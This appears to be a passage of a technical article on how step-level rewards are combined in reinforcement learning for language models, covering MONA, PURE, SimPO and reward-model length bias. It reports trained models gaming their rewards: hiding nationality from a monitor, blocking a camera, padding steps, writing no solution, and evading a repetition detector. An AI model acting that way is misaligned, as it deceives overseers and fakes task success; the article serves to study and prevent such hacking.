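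Changing only the nationality in the applications sharply reduced the ordinary model's score, which confirms that its decisions depended on nationality. The change did not affect the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as is possible without that information. The ordinary model hid the nationality even in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it, so the monitor's penalty did not cause the hiding.

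The third experiment used a simple program on a grid. The program earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box in the hole. A program that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then scored with both. With MONA, the program pushed in only one box, as intended.

In each experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary training and MONA the same step rewards, so the different results came from how the rewards passed between steps, not from how the researchers divided them. The coach method of Li, Ren and Yan adds all later scores to the credit for each action, so its step-by-step judgments do not provide MONA's protection. The MONA experiments are small and designed to make cheating possible, so they do not show how often ordinary training would lead to cheating elsewhere.

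### Why approval must not depend on the outcome

The source of the approval also affects whether the policy cheats. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from the rewritten application and used the result as the approval score. Cheating returned, even though training still did not pass later rewards back to earlier steps. The policy learned to hide the nationality in its tone because doing so influenced the fixed copy.

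MONA requires a step's score to reflect a supervisor's approval. Labels from sampled continuations depend instead on what happens after the step, and Farquhar and colleagues explicitly rule them out as a source of approval. Progress rewards also depend on what happens after the step, so a hidden signal that helps the prover reach the right answer counts as progress even if a person would not notice it.

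### What short-sighted training costs

MONA usually earns less measured reward than ordinary training because it doesn't optimize total reward. Some of the lost reward would have come from cheating and some from good strategies that the overseer did not recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. An overseer would probably not have approved the move in advance, since experts first thought it was a blunder and only later considered it brilliant.

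The loss depends on the overseer's foresight. If the approval equals the chance of success under the best possible policy, MONA finds the best policy. If it equals an expert's chance of success, the resulting policy is at least as good as the expert. When the researchers added errors to the approval scores in the grid experiment, the program had to plan further ahead to succeed, which also made it more likely to block the camera.

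MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write a program that recognized the expected tests and returned stored answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and considered it enough to monitor those systems and correct the reward.

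Uesato's experiment gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost, in an easy case, by ignoring later rewards when choosing each step. Training with the process model treated each step as a separate episode. The policy wrote 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest score, and later learned to imitate the result. When the policies wrote a single solution without selection, this method gave 34.4% wrong answers, compared with 31.2% for training that chose whole solutions with the outcome model. With selection among 96 solutions, the rates were 12.9% and 12.7%. The loss could be much larger on tasks where people find good strategies harder to recognize than the steps of a grade-school problem.

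## Sums, averages and minimums of partial scores

Turning step scores into a reward for a whole solution requires a rule for combining them. Most of the methods so far add the scores up, but a developer could also use the average, the lowest score or the last one. The choice of rule can determine whether the same scores encourage padding or brevity.

### Three solutions under four rules

Suppose a step judge scores each step between 0 and 1, and the policy can write three solutions to the same problem. One is brief, one is padded with restatements, and one has a serious error between two excellent steps.

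| | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0.7, 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Padded | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Flawed | 1.0, 0.2, 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.73 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The padded solution scores highest under the sum, the brief one under the minimum, and the flawed one under both the mean and the last score.

Each step with a positive score raises the sum, so summing favors longer solutions when the average step score is positive and shorter ones when it is negative. If we subtract 1 from every score in the table, the sums become −0.6, −2.0 and −0.8, and the brief solution has the highest sum. Adding a constant $c$ to every score adds $cn$ to the sum for a solution of $n$ steps, but does not change the ranking under the other three rules. Multiplying step probabilities also favors shorter solutions, because the logarithm of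 the product is a sum of terms that are never positive.

Under a mean, the policy gains by dropping any step that scores below the average. Dropping the flawed solution's middle step raises its mean from 0.73 to 1.0. This is harmful if the step was difficult but necessary and the judge was merely unsure of it. The minimum has the same weakness and rises from 0.2 to 1.0, while the sum falls from 2.2 to 2.0. The minimum also depends only on the worst step, so both excellent steps could drop to 0.3 without changing it.

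The last score works well only if the judge considers the earlier steps when it scores the final one. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) used the last score to choose among finished math solutions and found it slightly better than the product of the step scores.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, propose changing the rule for combining rewards without changing the rewards themselves. In their small example, the best policy depends on whether the same rewards are summed, averaged or reduced to their maximum. They suggest a maximum for drug discovery, where the aim is to find the most effective compound, and a minimum for network routing, where the worst link can limit the whole route.

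### Points for going in circles

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known failure of summed rewards in a program trained to play CoastRunners, a boat race in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but scored on average about 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to a shaping reward that was not potential-based.

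Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found similar behavior in a language model. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on math problems with PPO, giving it up to 1 point for each step and 5 points for a correct answer. The model learned to write many short steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97. One response earned 146.42 points, so it must have had more than 140 steps. As responses grew longer, some steps shrank to a single word or an emoji.

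Accuracy on MATH was 24.9% before training and 30.6% after training on correct answers alone. With the step scores added, it was 11.2% after one pass through the training data and kept getting worse.

A fixed penalty per step does not stop this if the repeated step earns more than the penalty. Dividing by length can fail too, because repeating a high-scoring sentence raises the average. Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions artificially and found that both remedies could still score the padded version above the original. They proposed two other changes to the score $r_k$ of step $k$:

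$$\text{Clip: } \min(r_k - \eta,\, 0), \qquad \text{Delta: } r_k - r_{k+1}.$$

With a threshold $\eta$ of 0.9, Clip gives 0 to a step that scores 0.98 and −0.7 to one that scores 0.2, so extra steps can no longer earn anything. Under Delta, the rewards from step $k$ onward telescope to $r_k$. A step's credit then includes its own score and the reward for the answer, but no later step scores. (The last step gets no step score, only the reward for the answer.)

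Accuracy was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both. The changes prevented the damage, but the best result was less than one percentage point above the accuracy from training on answers alone.

### Planning without solving

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reward hacking with step scores comes from summing them. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum score instead. They trained a step judge on the human labels from Lightman's experiment, then used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 competition problems.

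One of their examples is a nine-step solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps plan the solution, and the other six carry it out, with several errors. The table gives the judge's scores and the credit each step receives when there is no baseline or KL penalty.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
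| Credit, sum | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Credit, PURE | −0.14 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.32 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.05 |

With a sum, training makes the planning steps more likely and every solution step less likely, including the correct steps 4 and 6. The policy can therefore raise its reward by planning and then stopping. PURE discourages the whole response, especially the first wrong step.

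In experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with summed scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Training also collapsed when the researchers added a reward for verified correct answers on a tenth of the problems.

### The minimum as a reweighted sum

PURE multiplies each score $r_i$ by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

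$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i.$$

The rest of the training code still adds up rewards. When the temperature $T$ is close to zero, the worst step keeps almost all of its score and the others are weighted to almost zero, so the total is close to the minimum. When $T$ is very large, every weight approaches $1/n$ and the total approaches the mean. The example above uses $T = 1$, and the training runs used $T = 0.1$.

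If $w$ is the worst step, the return from step $t$ in the limit of zero temperature is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w.\end{cases}$$

This formula can give the wrong incentive when all scores are positive. Suppose the first step scores 0.5 and the second could score either 0.4 or 0.9. If the second step scores 0.4, it is the worst step, so its return is 0.4. If it scores 0.9, the first step is the worst, and the second step's return is 0 because it comes after the worst step. Training therefore favors the worse choice. If the lower score were −0.8 instead of 0.4, its return would be −0.8, and training would favor the better choice.

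Zhang omits the cutoff and describes PURE's rule as the lowest score from the current step onward. With that version, the returns would be 0.4 and 0.9, in the right order. Another solution, based on the telescoping identity, is to give the first step its own score and each later step the change it makes in the lowest score so far. The second step would then receive −0.1 or 0, and the total would still be the minimum. The PURE experiments do not show how much the cutoff matters in practice.

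### What the minimum rule achieved

The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks, using the best checkpoint from each run.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Verified answers only | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Step scores, minimum rule | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| Minimum rule, plus verified answers for 10% of problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

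Training with step scores and the minimum rule reached the same accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems as training on verified answers, in about 30% of the training steps. This comparison leaves out the human labels needed to train the judge.

The 53.3% depends heavily on one small benchmark, AMC23, where the combined reward reached 82.5% and each reward alone reached 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the three trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B each averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%. The combined reward also did best with the other two models, by 2 to 3 points.

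Cheng and colleagues observed three kinds of reward hacking:

- **Planning without solving.** This happened with summed scores.
- **Putting everything in one step.** This happened when the algorithm subtracted the average step reward of other responses at every step. A response with more steps then lost more, so the model learned to write a single enormous step. Subtracting a baseline for each token instead avoided the problem.
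- **Writing no solution at all.** The model wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The judge reads from left to right, so it gave such text a high score without knowing that no solution would follow.

The minimum rule does not prevent the last kind, because when a response has only one score, and that score is high, the minimum is also high. It appeared in every run that used step scores alone, at about training step 270 in the run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Adding verified answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems kept training stable.

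Even this combination failed in a run that doubled the weight of the step scores. At step 361, the model began to produce long, highly repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct. Training collapsed by step 365. When the researchers gave no reward to responses flagged by a repetition detector, the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed. The step judge also missed the repetition because its training data contained no such text.

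### Retesting with another judge

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reused PURE's code and minimum rule with new judges. A judge trained on human step labels failed sooner than in the original experiments. Qwen2.5-Math-7B exploited it within 50 updates, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model did so after several hundred. Adding verified answers for 10% of the problems did not reliably prevent the exploitation.

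A second judge learned from the same solutions, but its training target came from a language model's probabilities for where the first error occurs instead of from the solutions' labels. Both Math models completed training on this judge's scores alone with no sign of hacking, although Qwen2.5-7B eventually exploited it too. The minimum rule's protection therefore also depends on the judge, though the cause of the difference is still unclear. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which applies a similar idea to training step judges, also describes reinforcement learning on step scores as prone to hacking.

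### When one flaw does not ruin the whole

Taking the minimum of the partial scores suits a proof better than an essay, because one false step in a proof can invalidate everything after it. If nine sentences of an essay score 0.9 and one scores 0.2, the essay gets the same reward as one in which all ten score 0.2. Improving any of the other nine doesn't raise the reward until the worst sentence improves.

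The rule also gives no credit for recovering from a mistake. If a model makes an error and then corrects it, its steps might score 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The minimum is 0.1, the same as if the model had never corrected the error. This is a concern even in mathematics, because reasoning models often check their work and backtrack, habits that Cheng and colleagues describe as useful. The last-score rule would give credit for the correction if the judge took it into account when scoring the final step.

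When each part can only pass or fail, the minimum is an all-or-nothing reward. Such a reward can work poorly on long tasks. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter agent to complete tasks through a computer's command line, where automatic tests check the result. With an all-or-nothing reward, the agent solved at most 47.2% of the tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark, less than the 49.4% that fine-tuning on examples had already reached.

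The researchers then set the reward to the number of tests passed divided by 20 for every task. Trained with this reward, the fine-tuned model reached 64.0%. The two runs also differed in tasks, starting models and other settings, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the reward.

A reward based on the number of tests passed is a sum, and one based on the share passed is a mean. Passing 10 of 20 tests and passing 2 of 4 both give a share of 0.5, but the count-based rewards are 0.5 and 0.1. Yang and colleagues preferred the count because they had designed harder tasks to have more tests.

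Rewarding the count can also encourage an agent to keep working just to pass more tests. In experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, the number of turns per task grew out of control. In the main run, it roughly doubled from 10.4 to about 21 and then leveled off. The total reward is limited because each task has a fixed set of tests, about 35 at most, whereas the boat's targets kept reappearing. But long attempts still use a lot of compute. In one evaluation, the trained agent averaged 94.4 turns, compared with 31.5 before reinforcement learning.

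A developer can also combine the rules, for example by requiring every safety test to pass and adding points for optional features. PURE's experiments all concern mathematics, so they do not show which rule works best for such tasks.

### Length in preference training

The choice between a sum and a mean also arises when a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. DPO sums the log-ratios between the policy and a reference model, but a simpler reward uses only the policy's log-probabilities. Each token's log-probability is zero or negative, so a longer response usually has a lower sum.

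Suppose the preferred response has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.4, and the rejected one has 100 tokens with an average of −0.5. The sums are −80 and −50, so the preferred response is behind. If the rejected response stays the same, training has to raise the preferred response's average above −0.25 to put it ahead. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, argue that this pressure inflates the probabilities of long sequences and can degrade the text. Their method divides by the response length $|y|$:

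$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The preferred response now starts with the higher score, −0.4 against −0.5 before multiplying by $\beta$. SimPO also requires the preferred response to win by a set margin. *MDPO* (2025) calls SimPO one of the most popular preference methods.

The table compares three versions trained from the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The correlation is between a response's length and its average log-probability under the trained model. The win rate is from AlpacaEval 2, adjusted to reduce the effect of the judge's preference for long answers.

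| Reward | Correlation with length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities, with margin | 0.82 | 11.9% |
| Sum of log-ratios (DPO) | 0.59 | 15.1% |
| Average log-probability, with margin (SimPO) | 0.34 | 21.5% |

When SimPO's reward was not divided by length, the model wrote long, repetitive text. DPO reduces the disadvantage of long responses because its log-ratios all start at zero when training begins from the reference model. Much of SimPO's lead over DPO came from the margin, since the win rate fell to 16.8% without it. The correlations also do not translate directly into longer output, since DPO's responses were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter.

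Averaging has its own loophole, because adding highly predictable tokens to a response can raise its average log-probability. If 100 tokens average −0.5, adding 100 more at −0.05 raises the average to −0.275. SimPO trains on fixed pairs, so the policy cannot increase its reward by generating filler during training. A method that sampled new responses and rewarded their average log-probability would directly encourage filler.

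### Length bias without a sum

Whole-response reward models can favor long answers even though they don't add up partial scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer responses are overrepresented among the preferred ones in training data, so a reward model can learn to associate length with quality. According to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), reward models often give long responses high scores regardless of helpfulness.

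The current evidence is more mixed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer (about 184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (about 171) and a verbose version of the correct answer (about 477). A reward model without length bias should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is verbose.

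All five reward models showed some length bias. An older one often chose the correct answer when it was verbose, but did no better than chance when it was of ordinary length. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and often preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

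Fein and colleagues reduced both biases without retraining the models. They averaged the hidden representations of verbose correct answers and of concise ones separately, took the difference between the two averages, and removed the component in that direction from the hidden representation before computing the reward. This narrowed the gap without lowering accuracy on the original answers.

Other corrections have done more harm. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, earlier work tried balancing response lengths in the training data and separating length from quality inside the reward model. Both reduced the link between reward and length, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response.
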